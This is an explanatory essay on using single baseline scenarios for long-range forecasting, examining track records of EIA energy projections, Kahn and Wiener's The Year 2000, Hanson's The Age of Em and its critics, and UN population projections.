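# Coherent baseline scenarios as a basis for AI forecasting: track records, perturbed parameters and the conjunction fallacy

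## What a baseline scenario is and how its record can be scored

A baseline scenario is a single detailed, internally consistent account of the future that forecasters use as the reference for defining other cases. Demographers, energy analysts and climate researchers have used them for decades. Some AI forecasters now do the same, most visibly the AI Futures Project with its scenario AI 2027. They describe one course of events in full, then vary its assumptions to see how much the results change. The question is whether this is a sound basis for forecasting AI and acting on the forecast.

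### Terms

A variant is a version of the baseline in which the forecaster has changed one or more assumptions. Energy analysts call it a side case. Often the forecaster changes only a number, such as a growth rate, and keeps the structure of the account the same. That number is then called a perturbed parameter. For example, the *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) consists of one baseline running to 2050 and ten side cases. In the baseline, the US economy grows by 1.7% a year. Two side cases change that rate to 1.2% and 2.2%, which over 25 years would make the economy 35% and 72% larger than today's, respectively. In another side case, EIA assumes that the stock of AI servers keeps growing exponentially, and data-centre servers use 1,440 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2050, compared with 800 in the baseline.

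Some variants require changing several assumptions together. When EIA's analysts removed the latest vehicle-emission rules from the baseline, they also had to revise their assumptions about carmakers' product plans and the spread of charging stations, because the old ones no longer made sense without the rules.

A projection is a statement of what follows if certain assumptions hold, without a claim that they will. A forecast is a statement of what will happen or how probable it is. Demographers have long made nearly the same distinction. The National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000), a review of world population forecasts, quotes a dictionary of demography in which projections are "in general purely formal calculations" and a forecast is a projection whose assumptions someone considers realistic. The same table of numbers can therefore be a projection or a forecast, depending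 on what its makers claim.

Forecasters who distrust a single baseline can write several contrasting scenarios and treat none of them as the reference. They can also give a probability distribution, which attaches a probability to every range of outcomes. A chart from UN DESA (2019), the United Nations department that projects world population, has 80% and 95% bands around the central line. The percentages are the probabilities that the UN's demographers assign to the population staying inside each band. EIA's low and high cases put growth at 1.2% and 2.2%, but EIA doesn't say how likely growth is to fall between them.

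### Two meanings of "coherent"

People who favour detailed scenarios often praise them as coherent, a word with two meanings that are easy to confuse. A story is coherent if its parts fit together, with causes before effects and no contradictions. The *Annex I Glossary* of the IPCC, the UN's climate-science panel, uses the word in this sense when it defines a scenario as a plausible description based on a "coherent and internally consistent set of assumptions". A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the laws of probability. Under those laws, an event cannot be less likely to happen by a later date than by an earlier one, and two things together cannot be more probable than either one alone (the conjunction rule).

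Forecasts based on internally consistent scenarios can still contradict each other. Suppose an analyst hears a scenario in which a new power station gets its permit in 2027, takes three years to build and opens in 2030. The analyst puts the chance that the plant opens by 2030 at 40%. A week later, the analyst hears another scenario, in which local opposition grows, costs rise and the owner gives up in 2033, and now puts the chance that the plant opens by 2035 at 30%. The second estimate should be at least 40%, because any plant that opens by 2030 has also opened by 2035.

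Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, thought this mistake likely enough to warn their forecasters against it in the instructions. They also describe a subtler mistake in combining risks over time. If nuclear war has a 1% chance each year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one war in a century is 1 − (1 − 0.01)^100, or 63.4%. Adding the yearly risks gives 100%, and averaging them gives 1%. Plotting a scenario carefully doesn't correct either error. Even a forecaster whose probabilities obey every law of probability can be badly wrong about the world.

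### "It was a projection, not a forecast"

When a baseline misses, its makers often reply that they never offered it as a forecast. The demographer Keyfitz (1984), in *The Social and Political Context of Population Forecasting*, described the division of responsibility behind this reply. A statistical agency cannot take responsibility for describing the future, so it answers only for working out its assumptions, and users take responsibility for treating the result as a forecast. Keyfitz thought this natural for institutions that have to protect themselves while providing a needed service. He also acknowledged that it was convenient, because a projection can lead readers to believe the middle figure while leaving its author free to deny later that it was a forecast.

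EIA still writes that its results "are not predictions of what will happen" and that nobody should regard the baseline as the most likely case. It has renamed the baseline from "Reference case" to "Counterfactual Baseline". The introduction to its projections lists federal, state and local governments, industry, trade associations and other planners as users. IPCC (2014) also described baseline scenarios as "counterfactual constructions", and the Council on Contemporary Families' *Don't Panic* says that demographers cannot foresee the future.

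This defence has some merit. If analysts assume that current law stays fixed and the legislature changes it, their projection will miss, but the miss is no evidence that they misunderstand energy markets. The conditional claim should therefore be scored separately. Anyone with the model can do this by entering the true growth rates, prices and laws and checking whether the model then gives the right answer. If it doesn't, the fault may be a structural error, meaning that the model includes the wrong causes or links them incorrectly, which changing its parameters cannot fix.

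The gap between a baseline figure and the outcome still matters to anyone who planned around the figure, as many people do. The National Research Council notes that many users treat the medium variant of a population projection as a forecast. If a town builds a school for 600 pupils because the baseline figure was 600, and only 450 enrol, it has 150 empty places whether the figure was called a projection or a forecast. EIA accepts in practice that such gaps matter, since it publishes a Retrospective, described in its *AEO2026 Release Presentation*, that compares its past projections with what happened.

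### Four measures of a record

To illustrate the scoring, suppose that in 2015 an agency projects the electricity use of five regions in 2025, in terawatt-hours, with a low–high range for each. The table compares these projections with the outcomes and with a naive forecast that use stays at its 2015 level. A detailed scenario should beat a simple rule like this one.

| Region | Baseline | Range | Outcome | Baseline error | Naive forecast | Naive error |
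|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110 | 95–125 | 100 | +10% | 95 | −5% |
| B | 240 | 210–270 | 200 | +20% | 188 | −6% |
| C | 57 | 52–62 | 50 | +14% | 52 | +4% |
| D | 76 | 70–82 | 80 | −5% | 72 | −10% |
| E | 424 | 388–460 | 400 | +6% | 380 | −5% |

Bias is the average signed error. For the baseline it is (10 + 20 + 14 − 5 + 6) / 5, or +9%, so the projections were too high on average. The average percentage error, which ignores the signs, is (10 + 20 + 14 + 5 + 6) / 5, or 11%. The two figures are close because most of the error is in the same direction. If the bias had been near zero and the average error still 11%, the overestimates and underestimates would have roughly cancelled out.

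Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated range. The outcomes for regions B and C fell below their ranges, so coverage is three out of five, or 60%. If the agency meant each range to have an 80% chance of containing the outcome, 60% is too low, but five cases are weak evidence. Even with well-calibrated 80% ranges, three or fewer of five independent outcomes would fall inside about 26% of the time. If the agency attached no probability to the range, as with most high and low variants, there is no target to compare coverage with.

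The naive forecast, which assumes that nothing will change, has an average percentage error of 6%. The agency's detailed regional forecast was less accurate, with an error of 11% over ten years. That error might have seemed acceptable without the comparison.

Forecasts that give the probability of a single event need a different measure, usually the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave an event 90% scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it does not, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

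### Why long-range records are hard to score

These measures need precise statements, known outcomes and a fair number of cases. Forecasts of ten years or more seldom supply all three. Luke Muehlhauser went through the records of past long-range forecasting for a grant-making foundation that wanted to know how far it could rely on such forecasts, and reported in Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that it was difficult to learn much of value from them. (The foundation has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving.)

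Much of the difficulty in scoring forecasts comes from vague wording. One forecast from 1964 was that "reliable" weather forecasts would come into use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of how accurate a reliable forecast must be. A 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 is specific enough for anyone to mark right or wrong. But even a precise forecast can still be hard to score. When researchers checked a 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, they found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over.

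Forecasters also rarely state how confident they are. A forecaster who is right half the time is well calibrated if they claimed 50% confidence, but overconfident if they claimed 90%. Words are too vague to replace the number. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the plan a "fair chance" of success, and the man who wrote the phrase later said he had meant odds of three to one against. Muehlhauser also found that most forecasting exercises can't be compared with a naive forecast, and that, as far as he could tell, nobody connected with the most prominent long-range studies had ever gone back to check them.

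Tetlock and colleagues avoided most of these faults but still had too few outcomes. They asked 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 to estimate the chance that each of about twenty countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years, and scored the answers in 2022. Specialists in nuclear proliferation did better than the others, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. At 10 and 25 years they also comfortably beat both a rule of "no change" and a rule that used the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. Specialists had no advantage in forecasting changes to national borders.

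The nuclear result is encouraging for long-range forecasting, but it rests on only three events: the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998 and the North Korean test of 2006. Even these may not be fully independent, since Pakistan's tests followed India's within the same year. Across both topics, 65% of the judgements were exactly zero, and *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up discussion, gives easy questions as one likely reason for the high scores.

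A baseline scenario makes this shortage worse because its many figures depend on a few shared assumptions, so they tend to be right or wrong together. If the figures for all five regions in the example above relied on one national growth rate, the five errors would provide little more evidence than one.

### The Mullins study

Open Philanthropy also commissioned *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), which drew 769 forecasts with horizons of at least ten years from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, including *The Limits to Growth* and reports from NASA and the United Nations. All but eight forecasts were specific enough to assess. Mullins's team could establish the outcomes of 435 and analysed 423 of them, after removing 12 extreme misses. They counted a forecast as successful if the event occurred within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of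 the predicted date, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 had to come true between 1997 and 2003.

By that standard 152 of the 423 succeeded, or 36%. Mullins calculated that random guesses at the date would succeed 21% of the time. The rates differed by method:

| Method | Successes | Forecasts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 38 | 78 | 49% |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 15 | 36 | 42% |
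| Models | 41 | 107 | 38% |
| Gaming and scenarios | 40 | 128 | 31% |
| Expert opinion | 10 | 58 | 17% |

Two further methods had fewer than ten forecasts each. Quantitative trends did better than both scenarios and models, but only the difference from scenarios is statistically significant. Forecasts about the economy did worse than those on any other subject, at about 18%. Predicted dates were as likely to be too late as too early.

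The data only weakly support the conclusion that extending a trend works better than writing detailed scenarios. More than half of the scenario forecasts came from one document, the OECD's *Facing the Future* of 1979, and scenario writers supplied over half of the forecasts about the economy, so the effects of the method, the document and the difficulty of the subject are hard to separate. The category "gaming and scenarios" also differs from one baseline with perturbed parameters, which could equally fall under models in this classification.

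Some of the findings are also weaker than they look. Mullins concluded that all seven methods beat random guessing, but her test could only show that a method was clearly worse than guessing, so passing it doesn't show that a method was better. Scenarios, models and quantitative trends scored well above the 21% expected from guessing, but expert opinion scored below it. Success rates were similar at ten years (34%) and beyond twenty (37%), but the 30% rule allows a ten-year forecast three years of error on each side and a thirty-year forecast nine.

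Open Philanthropy objected more fundamentally that the study treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. A 1978 forecast put the share of Canadian women in registered employment at 55.2% in 1990. This was close to the true figure of 58.5%, but the study marked the forecast a failure because the share had already reached 55% in 1985. Open Philanthropy advised against drawing major conclusions from the results. Official population and energy projections are easier to score because the agencies publish figures for specific years, make new projections on a schedule, and can compare the results with official statistics.

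## The case for a single baseline: The Year 2000 and The Age of Em

Few forecasters have both argued for a single baseline and worked one out at book length. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener did so in *The Year 2000* (1967), as did the economist Robin Hanson in *The Age of Em* (2016), which describes a future economy run by computer copies of human minds. We can now compare Kahn and Wiener's account with events, but Hanson's scenario lies up to a century ahead, so his critics have had to test his reasoning instead.

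### The standard world and its variations

Kahn was known as a nuclear strategist before he co-founded the Hudson Institute, where he and Wiener wrote *The Year 2000*. Kahn and Wiener (1967) summarised their method in *Toward the Year 2000*, a special issue of the journal *Daedalus*. They began with thirteen long-running trends, including economic growth, urbanisation, rising literacy and a growing capacity for mass destruction, and assumed that all would continue. They then projected population and output for the major countries.

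The Year 2000 calls its baseline "surprise-free", meaning that it "seems less surprising than any other specific possibility". The baseline differs from a simple extension of current trends because it also includes the theory and evidence that shape present expectations. For example, extending the trend gave a world population of 7.2 billion in 2000, while the surprise-free figure was 6.4 billion.

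They used these projections to build the "standard world", a baseline scenario under another name. In it, the United States, Japan, Canada and much of western Europe have become "postindustrial" by 2000, with incomes above $4,000 a head in 1965 dollars and most economic activity in services. About half of all Americans live in three giant urban regions, which the pair named Boswash, Chipitts and Sansan. China, India and four other large, poor countries have partly industrialised.

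The Year 2000 describes eight "canonical variations" on its standard world. Two are more integrated, with arms control and close consultation between governments. Three are more inward-looking, nearly as peaceful and prosperous but with little coordination. Three are in greater disarray, violent but without a war between the great powers. Within these groups, the Communist movement may gain or lose strength, and Europe or Japan may become more dynamic.

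In every variation, the major economies keep growing, ships cross the seas freely except in wars and great crises, and the borders of long-established nations hardly move. Kahn and Wiener gave ranges for the numbers. American output, $692 billion in 1965, could be anywhere from under $1,500 billion to nearly $4,000 billion in 2000. But they didn't connect these ranges to the politics. They thought it reasonable, though not inevitable, that an integrated world would grow faster than one in disarray, but they let the ten largest countries develop along roughly the same lines in every variation.

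In The Year 2000, Kahn and Wiener chose a single baseline for a practical reason. Over thirty years, no single course of events may look more likely than its rivals, so an analyst who waits for a clear favourite will never explore any of them. They accepted that their choice was almost arbitrary, and used the surprise-free projection because even a sceptical reader could treat it as a standard for comparison and disagreement. They did not expect it to come true, writing that a third of a century without many surprises would itself be very surprising. They also doubted that anyone in 1900 or 1933 could have foreseen most of the events that dominated the next 33 years.

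Kahn (1967), in *The Use of Scenarios*, an extract from the book, added that a detailed story forces analysts to work through interactions that they can avoid in an abstract discussion. He conceded that scenarios may do "little or nothing" for the possibilities they leave out, and warned against keeping to the most probable ones. The sociologist Daniel Bell, who chaired the commission the pair were writing for, wanted several futures from the start. He argued in the same journal issue that a single projection might be wrong, and that preoccupation with one picture might close off better alternatives. Experiments can test his claim about preoccupation, because it concerns how people use scenarios.

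### The standard world against the real one

Kahn and Wiener's population figures were mostly accurate. The world had about 6.1 billion people in 2000, so their surprise-free figure was 5% too high, while extending the trend would have overshot by 18%. Their figures for China (1.3 billion) and India (1 billion) were within about 3% of the outcome. They were less accurate for the United States and the Soviet Union. They expected 320 million people in the United States, where the census counted 281 million, and 350 million in the Soviet Union, whose fifteen successor states had about 290 million.

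Their income projections are less impressive. American output slightly more than tripled between 1965 and 2000, to roughly $2,200 billion in 1965 dollars. That is inside their range, but the range was wide, covering annual growth from about 2% to 5%, and their best estimate was near the top.

The book's political forecasts were its least accurate. Its list of countries for 2000 includes the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, none of which still existed by then. Two of the eight variations had a weakened Communist movement, but all eight kept the borders of established nations nearly fixed, so none allowed for the breakup of the Soviet Union. According to Time's review, *The Shape of Tomorrow*, Kahn and Wiener thought that political stability was likely and would probably keep the old nations free of invasion. Soviet-led troops invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968. One of the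 surprises they set aside was China growing by 10% a year, close to its actual growth rate in the last two decades of the century.

The Year 2000 had said that surprises would come, so these misses don't show that it misjudged the odds. But its eight variations, chosen by people who had studied the subject for years, left out some of the largest political changes of the period. Someone who planned for the baseline and all eight variations would still have been unprepared for the end of the Soviet Union.

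### Albright's test of the technology forecasts

The book also lists 100 technical innovations that its authors thought very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel of eight experts check the list. Muehlhauser (2016) describes how the panel worked in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*. Each judge rated every forecast on a five-point scale, where 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 a good prediction that had come true, 3 "not yet", 4 "just wrong" and 5 "What were they thinking?" Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

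About 45% of the forecasts passed. The best rated included cheap worldwide communication, pervasive business use of computers and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. A forecast could fail even when seven of the eight judges thought it had come true, because seven ratings of 2 and one of 3 average 2.125. The 45% may therefore understate how many forecasts most of the panel accepted.

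About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were right, compared with less than about half in every other field. Albright attributes the difference to steady trends. By 1967 computers had been getting more capable and cheaper for years, and they continued to do so. The oceanographer Roger Revelle's forecasts in *Toward the Year 2000* fit this explanation. He extended the existing trend to predict that the air in 2000 would hold about 25% more carbon dioxide than in 1900, and it did. The effect on temperature depends on causes that scientists then understood poorly, and he could say only that it might be anywhere from a few tenths of a degree to three or four degrees.

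Albright's test is indirect evidence about baselines because the 100 items are separate forecasts, most of which could come true or fail regardless of the standard world's politics.

The test is more informative about the authors' confidence. They wrote that for each item one could find a responsible opinion giving it a "great likelihood" of success before 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates. If they meant that 90 to 95 of the 100 items would come true, they were badly overconfident. Muehlhauser gives several reasons for caution. Nobody in 1967 asked other experts for their odds on the same items, so we can't tell how hard the forecasts were. Many items, such as new techniques for keeping physically fit, are too vague to score with confidence. The authors also denied trying to predict any particular aspect of the future. And a "great likelihood" might mean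 only 65–90%, which would make the overconfidence milder.

He nevertheless favoured the harsher reading because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds from 1:5 to 5:1 correspond to probabilities from 17% to 83%, so each item on the main list should have been above 83%. The *Daedalus* article supports this reading. In it, they introduce the 100 items as areas where innovation "will almost certainly occur", and say that they included the last fifty partly to show how easy it is to produce such a list.

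Hanson later cited *The Year 2000* as a particularly accurate book, in a passage quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016). He scored it at 80% for computing and communication and 50% for other technology. The 50% is too high. If 45% of the whole list passed and computing did much better than that, the other fields together must have scored below 45%.

The reviewer at Slate Star Codex also objected that most of Hanson's examples of successful forecasting were simple numerical estimates, 10 to 30 years ahead. The only one as broad in scope as *The Age of Em* was a 1900 article by the engineer John Watkins, whose predictions included strawberries as large as apples and an English alphabet without C, X and Q. The reviewer judged only eight of the article's 28 predictions even somewhat correct.

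### Hanson's argument for simple baselines

Kahn and Wiener chose the least surprising course of events as their baseline. In Overcoming Bias' *Rah Simple Scenarios*, a post on his blog, Hanson argued that it is often better to choose a simple one, even if a rival is more likely. His argument has four steps:

1. It is useful to define scenarios by how they depart from a common baseline.
2. Such a baseline helps only if analysts can work out what follows from it and from its variations.
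3. Some likely events make both harder to work out.
4. A baseline should therefore sometimes leave out an event that will probably happen.

Hanson uses war as an example. Even if a war between India and Pakistan were more likely than not within a century, he would start from a world without major wars, then add that war, or one between China and Taiwan, and see what changes. If the baseline already contained a war between India and Pakistan, every other scenario would be harder to describe as a variation on it. Economists similarly start from competitive markets. They don't think most markets are competitive, but supply and demand are easy to analyse there, and they can treat many other situations as shifts in one or the other.

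A simple baseline can still be useless. If an asteroid kills everyone, as Hanson points out, the social consequences are very easy to forecast. He would choose some features because they matter to the question, others because they are far more likely than the alternatives, and the rest because they simplify the analysis. He also grants that a most-probable baseline has an advantage, since variations on it may have similar probabilities to one another.

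The argument is sound as advice on where to begin, but the figures from a simple baseline are not yet a forecast. Suppose trade between two countries in 2100 would be 100 without a war and 80 with one, and that war has a 60% chance. The expected value is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 80, or 88, and the more likely outcome is 80, so the baseline figure of 100 is neither. An analyst who starts by assuming peace has to factor in the probability of war before anyone uses the result.

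Hanson compares his approach to looking for lost keys under the lamppost. The keys probably aren't there, but the light gives the searcher a fixed point for planning a search of the dark. A commenter on the post accepted the use of simplified cases, which every science needs, but objected that a short list of scenarios can leave out rare, extreme events. Kahn and Wiener's variations had this fault, which a simpler baseline would not have fixed.

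### Can one baseline be both simple and likely?

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) applies the method to one technology. An "em" is a computer model of a particular person's brain, made from a detailed scan and close enough to the original to talk, learn and work. He guesses that the next great economic change will come from machines able to replace human workers wholesale, and that the first such machines will be ems, arriving within roughly a century. He also assumes that engineers will understand brains too poorly to improve ems much, and that other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive.

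Most of the rest follows from applying standard economics, physics and psychology to these assumptions. Employers can copy a good worker as often as they like, so wages fall close to the cost of running the hardware. Most ems are copies of about a thousand exceptionally productive people, and all the copies of one person form a "clan" that looks after its members. The typical em thinks a thousand times faster than a human. Humans live on their investments. The economy doubles about every month, and the era may last only a year or two.

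Hanson makes two claims about this scenario. In the book's *Introduction* (2016), he says he wants a simple baseline "from which it is easiest to project variations", and that the actual future will probably be stranger. But he also rates the scenario as the most likely one if emulation happens, as Baum (2017) points out in *The Social Science of Computerized Brains*, a review of the book. In his chapter summary, Hanson combines the two claims, saying he set each parameter either to its most likely value or to a simple one that supports further analysis.

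A baseline assumption can serve both analysis and forecasting only where the simplest value is also the most likely. Hanson usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation, which makes em wages easy to calculate. Governments might restrict the copying of workers, but Hanson argues that this would take strong global coordination and surveillance, which are hard to manage. That is a reason to think light regulation is likely, and readers can dispute it. An assumption made only for convenience comes with no such argument, so readers need to know whether each assumption was chosen because it is likely or only because it is convenient.

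Calling a scenario "most likely" is also a weaker claim than it sounds. If a scenario rests on ten independent assumptions, each 80% likely, the probability that all ten hold is 0.8^10, or about 11%. That scenario can still be the single most likely combination, even though it will fail about nine times in ten. Hanson's own estimate of his book's worth is modest. In a passage quoted by Slate Star Codex, he expects his analysis to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10% overall, though "usefully inform" is too vague to score later. If the analysis is useless when the assumptions fail, those figures imply about a one-in-three chance that the assumptions hold.

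According to an article from the Future of Life Institute, Hanson also thinks that a picture of what is likely to happen if nobody acts can help people work out how to change it. This use requires a scenario that is likely, not just simple, because someone who wants to know the effect of a tax on copying ems has to compare it with what would probably happen without the tax. The scenario's timing is also a problem. MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson* notes that he places the baseline some way after the arrival of ems. He has explained elsewhere that the arrival itself would be jerky and especially hard to forecast, but governments would have to make most of their decisions during that period.

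### How much survives a changed assumption

Baum called the book a rich baseline for future study, but noted that Hanson discusses variations only briefly, in a chapter near the end. The main advantage of a simple baseline is that it is easy to vary, and Hanson left most of that work to others. Baum also found some inferences strained. To support the claim that ems would gain by crowding into cities, Hanson cites a press article about the size of Amazon's data centres.

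Baum started from Hanson's scenario but reached a different conclusion about the fate of humans. Hanson hopes that humans can keep their wealth because ems will rely on the same laws and financial system, much as workers today don't rob retired people. Baum thought that such capable, profit-seeking ems would find ways to trick or threaten humans out of their property, leaving people to die out or scrape by. Both accounts are internally consistent, so checking for coherence can't show which is right.

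The economist Bryan Caplan made a similar point on Econlib. Ems live through millennia in one human year. If each generation had only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, he put the chance of it happening within a human year at around 40%. That implies about 100 generations, since 1 − 0.995^100 is 39%. Hanson replied that he had offered "a reasonable hope", not a guarantee, and that he could say little about what would follow the em era.

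Caplan's main objection concerns who gets copied. Hanson expects employers to choose very able, driven people, while Caplan expects them to choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics content to serve, and to treat the copies as slaves. In a later Econlib post (2016), he concluded that if he is right about this, at least 90% of Hanson's details are wrong. He put Hanson at the 20th percentile for accuracy and at least the 99th for number of forecasts, compared with other social scientists given the same task.

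Hanson answered that most of his predictions would survive even if Caplan's main criticisms were right, and challenged him to check five pages chosen at random. Bet On It's *Hanson's Predictions* gives Caplan's verdicts:

| Page | Subject | Caplan's view if ems are robot-like |
|---|---|---|
| 189 | Faster growth | Growth speeds up, but by a few percentage points a year |
| 216 | Giant em cities | Doubtful |
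| 241 | Clans and their work | No reason for clans to form |
| 304 | Em identity | Ems identify with their owners and have little personality |
| 336 | Humans as wealthy retirees | Basically right, though humans would own everything |

He lowered his estimate from 90% wrong to 80%, and admitted that he wasn't sure how to score the exercise. Five pages are a small sample, and he was judging a dispute he was part of. But he was right to ask how much of a baseline still holds when one assumption changes. Much of what Hanson says about competition and human wealth still held, but most of what he says about how ems organise and see themselves did not.

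Hanson and Caplan continued the argument in *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin*, on Bet On It. Hanson said that the best comparison for ems is the few hundred most productive people alive, and that nobody motivates them with threats of pain. Caplan replied that those people are free to quit, whereas Stalin's nuclear scientists were not and worked hard and fast in fear of death.

Hanson and Caplan were even further apart on growth. An economy that doubles every month grows 4,096-fold in a year. Hanson pointed out that the moves to farming and then to industry had also brought huge jumps in growth, despite whatever obstacles stood in the way. Caplan thought that monthly doubling would require overcoming an accelerating series of bottlenecks, and gave it a one-in-a-million chance even if ems arrive. An analyst could treat the growth rate as a perturbed parameter and try Caplan's few percentage points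 instead, but then an era that Hanson expects to be over within a year or two could last for generations.

### When the premise fails

A small change to an assumption can lead to a scenario far from the baseline. Bayesian Investor's *The Age of Em* (2016), another review of Hanson's book, considers what would happen if engineers could modify emulated brains a little more easily than Hanson assumes. They might produce minds far beyond human ability by adjusting the intelligence of emulated bonobos. The reviewer thinks this scenario is harder to analyse and would try to understand Hanson's first. Hanson makes the same argument for simplicity, but the harder scenario would matter more if it happened.

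The scenario depends on brain emulation, but AI has so far developed by another route. Developers train artificial neural networks on large amounts of text, images and other data, without scanning brains. The resulting systems already write software and do a wide range of office work, while nobody has yet emulated a human brain. Hanson allowed about a century for emulation, so it may still come. But he also assumed that other AI would be less than halfway to human ability by then, which now looks very unlikely.

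Changing em speeds, wages or growth rates can't fix this, because the error would be structural. Some of Hanson's reasoning may still apply. Developers can copy ordinary AI software too, so wages for the work it can do might fall towards the cost of running it. But his conclusions about clans, retirement and romance would not carry over, because they depend on workers having human minds.

Hanson thought brain emulation and conventional software needed separate baselines. In a 2015 funding proposal, attached to George Mason University's *Proposal Budget Summary*, he asked for $264,525 over three years to analyse a scenario in which human-level AI comes from the steady accumulation of software tools. He expected this transition to be easier to forecast than one based on emulation, because software below human level is already useful, while a partial emulation is much less so. Forecasters who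 follow his example need a baseline for each route to AI and an estimate of how likely each route is. They can't get that estimate by varying the assumptions within any one baseline.

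## United Nations population projections

The United Nations has published 28 rounds of world population estimates and projections since 1951, most of them with one baseline and a few variants. Demographers have compared the older rounds with later data, so these projections provide one of the longest records of how accurate a baseline scenario has been.

### How a projection works

UN demographers use the cohort-component method. A cohort is a group of people born in the same period, and the components are births, deaths and migration. Keilman (1998), in *How Accurate Are the United Nations World Population Projections?*, describes the procedure:

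1. Start with the number of people of each sex in each five-year age group.
2. Apply an assumed death rate to each group. The survivors move up to the next age group.
3. Add the people of that age and sex who arrive, and subtract those who leave.
4. Multiply the number of women of each childbearing age by an assumed birth rate. The surviving babies become the new youngest group.
5. Repeat the steps with the new population.

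Suppose a country has 500,000 women aged 25 to 29. If 99.6% survive the next five years, and 7,000 more immigrate than emigrate, the country will then have 505,000 women aged 30 to 34. If women in their late twenties average 0.1 births a year, and their number stays near 500,000, they will have about 250,000 babies over the five years. The UN makes such calculations for 237 countries and areas. In 2022 it switched from five-year age groups and time steps to single years, according to the UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024).

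Demographers summarise birth rates with the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if, at each age, she had children at the current rate for women of that age. At about 2.1, the replacement level, a population without migration eventually stops growing or shrinking.

The first decades of a population projection are comparatively easy because most of the people in it have already been born, an advantage that a baseline for a fast-changing technology lacks. In a 20-year projection, an error in birth rates cannot change the number of 30-year-olds. The National Research Council found that projections of the population between roughly 15 and 64 were within 2% of the actual number for major world regions. Most of the women who will give birth in the next twenty years are already alive too. The UN Population Division attributes 79% of the world's expected population growth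 through 2054, or 1.4 billion people, to the number of young people alive today.

### The medium, high and low variants

The UN's baseline is its medium variant. According to *Methodology* on populationclock.org, women have about half a child more in the high variant than in the medium, and about half a child fewer in the low variant. If medium fertility in a country is 2.1, the low variant has 1.6. At 1.6, each generation is about a quarter smaller than the one before, and after three generations less than half the original number remains.

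The UN's high and low variants perturb only fertility, so, as Keilman pointed out, they ignore errors in death rates, migration and the starting population. In all but one of the sets of projections for which he compared life expectancy, the UN underestimated how long people would live. Its projections from 1970 put world life expectancy for 1985–90 at 60.7 years, when the actual figure was 63.0, and none of the variants assumed a higher life expectancy.

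Keilman called the UN's projections "surprise-free" because they assume steady social and economic development. Kahn and Wiener had used the same term for their own baseline. The projections missed surprises such as the fall in life expectancy in Central and Eastern Europe. Keilman recommended adding high and low paths for life expectancy and combining high with high and low with low, though he acknowledged that this can be criticised on statistical grounds.

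### The record for the world, countries and age groups

In 1958 the UN projected a world population of 6.28 billion in 2000, which was 3.6% higher than the estimate of 6.06 billion that the National Research Council compared it with. The UN's forecasts for 2000 from 1958 onwards were all too high, by 2.8% on average and by 7% in the worst case, the 1968 forecast. They were too high mainly because fertility fell faster than expected in several countries during the 1990s.

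Our World in Data's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (2023) extended the check to 2020. Most projections made since 1968 were within 1–2% of the latest estimates, and none was off by more than 5%. This disagrees with the 7% error above, perhaps partly because the UN keeps revising its estimates of past populations. It changed its estimate of the 1950 world population seventeen times between 1951 and 1996.

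The UN also did better than a simple rule. Its worst forecast for 2000 had less than half the 18% error of Kahn and Wiener's extended growth trend.

The National Research Council found much larger errors for countries and for some age groups:

| Projection | Error |
|---|---|
| World total in 2000 | 2.8% on average |
| Country totals, 5 years ahead | 4.8% on average |
| Country totals, 30 years ahead | 17% on average |
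| Countries under 1 million people, 20 years ahead | 19% on average |
| Countries of 100 million or more, 20 years ahead | 4% on average |
| Children under 5 in Europe and Northern America, 15 years ahead | 12% too high |
| People aged 80 and over in the same regions, 15 years ahead | 12% too low |

For some countries the error was above 50%. Migration was one cause, since forecasters got even its direction right only 60% of the time. Another was errors in the starting population. Keilman notes that Nigeria's 1991 census showed a population of 88 million instead of the expected 123 million. Such mistakes explain most of the error in a five-year projection but only about a tenth of it after thirty years, when wrong birth, death and migration rates matter far more.

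Keilman separated errors in the starting population from later errors by following each cohort. If the UN had 5% too many people aged 35 to 39 at the start, he subtracted 5 percentage points from the error for 40- to 44-year-olds five years later. After this correction, the errors in the world's age structure that came from wrong birth and death rates were below 1%, but corrected errors for individual regions were often much larger.

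Poor starting data remain a problem. In the 2024 revision, the UN had a population count from 2019 or later for only 114 of its 237 countries and areas, and for 23 the latest census was taken before 2009.

### How errors cancel

The projected world total is more accurate than most of its parts because errors in opposite directions offset each other. If the UN projects 10 million people too many in one country and 8 million too few in another, the world total is 2 million too high. Migration errors should cancel out in the world total, because everyone who leaves one country arrives in another.

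Errors in different age groups also cancel. Suppose a country will have a million children under 5 and a million people over 80. With errors like those for Europe and Northern America, the projection would have 120,000 too many children and 120,000 too few old people, but their combined number would be exactly right. Anyone who planned from it would still build too many nursery places and too few care homes.

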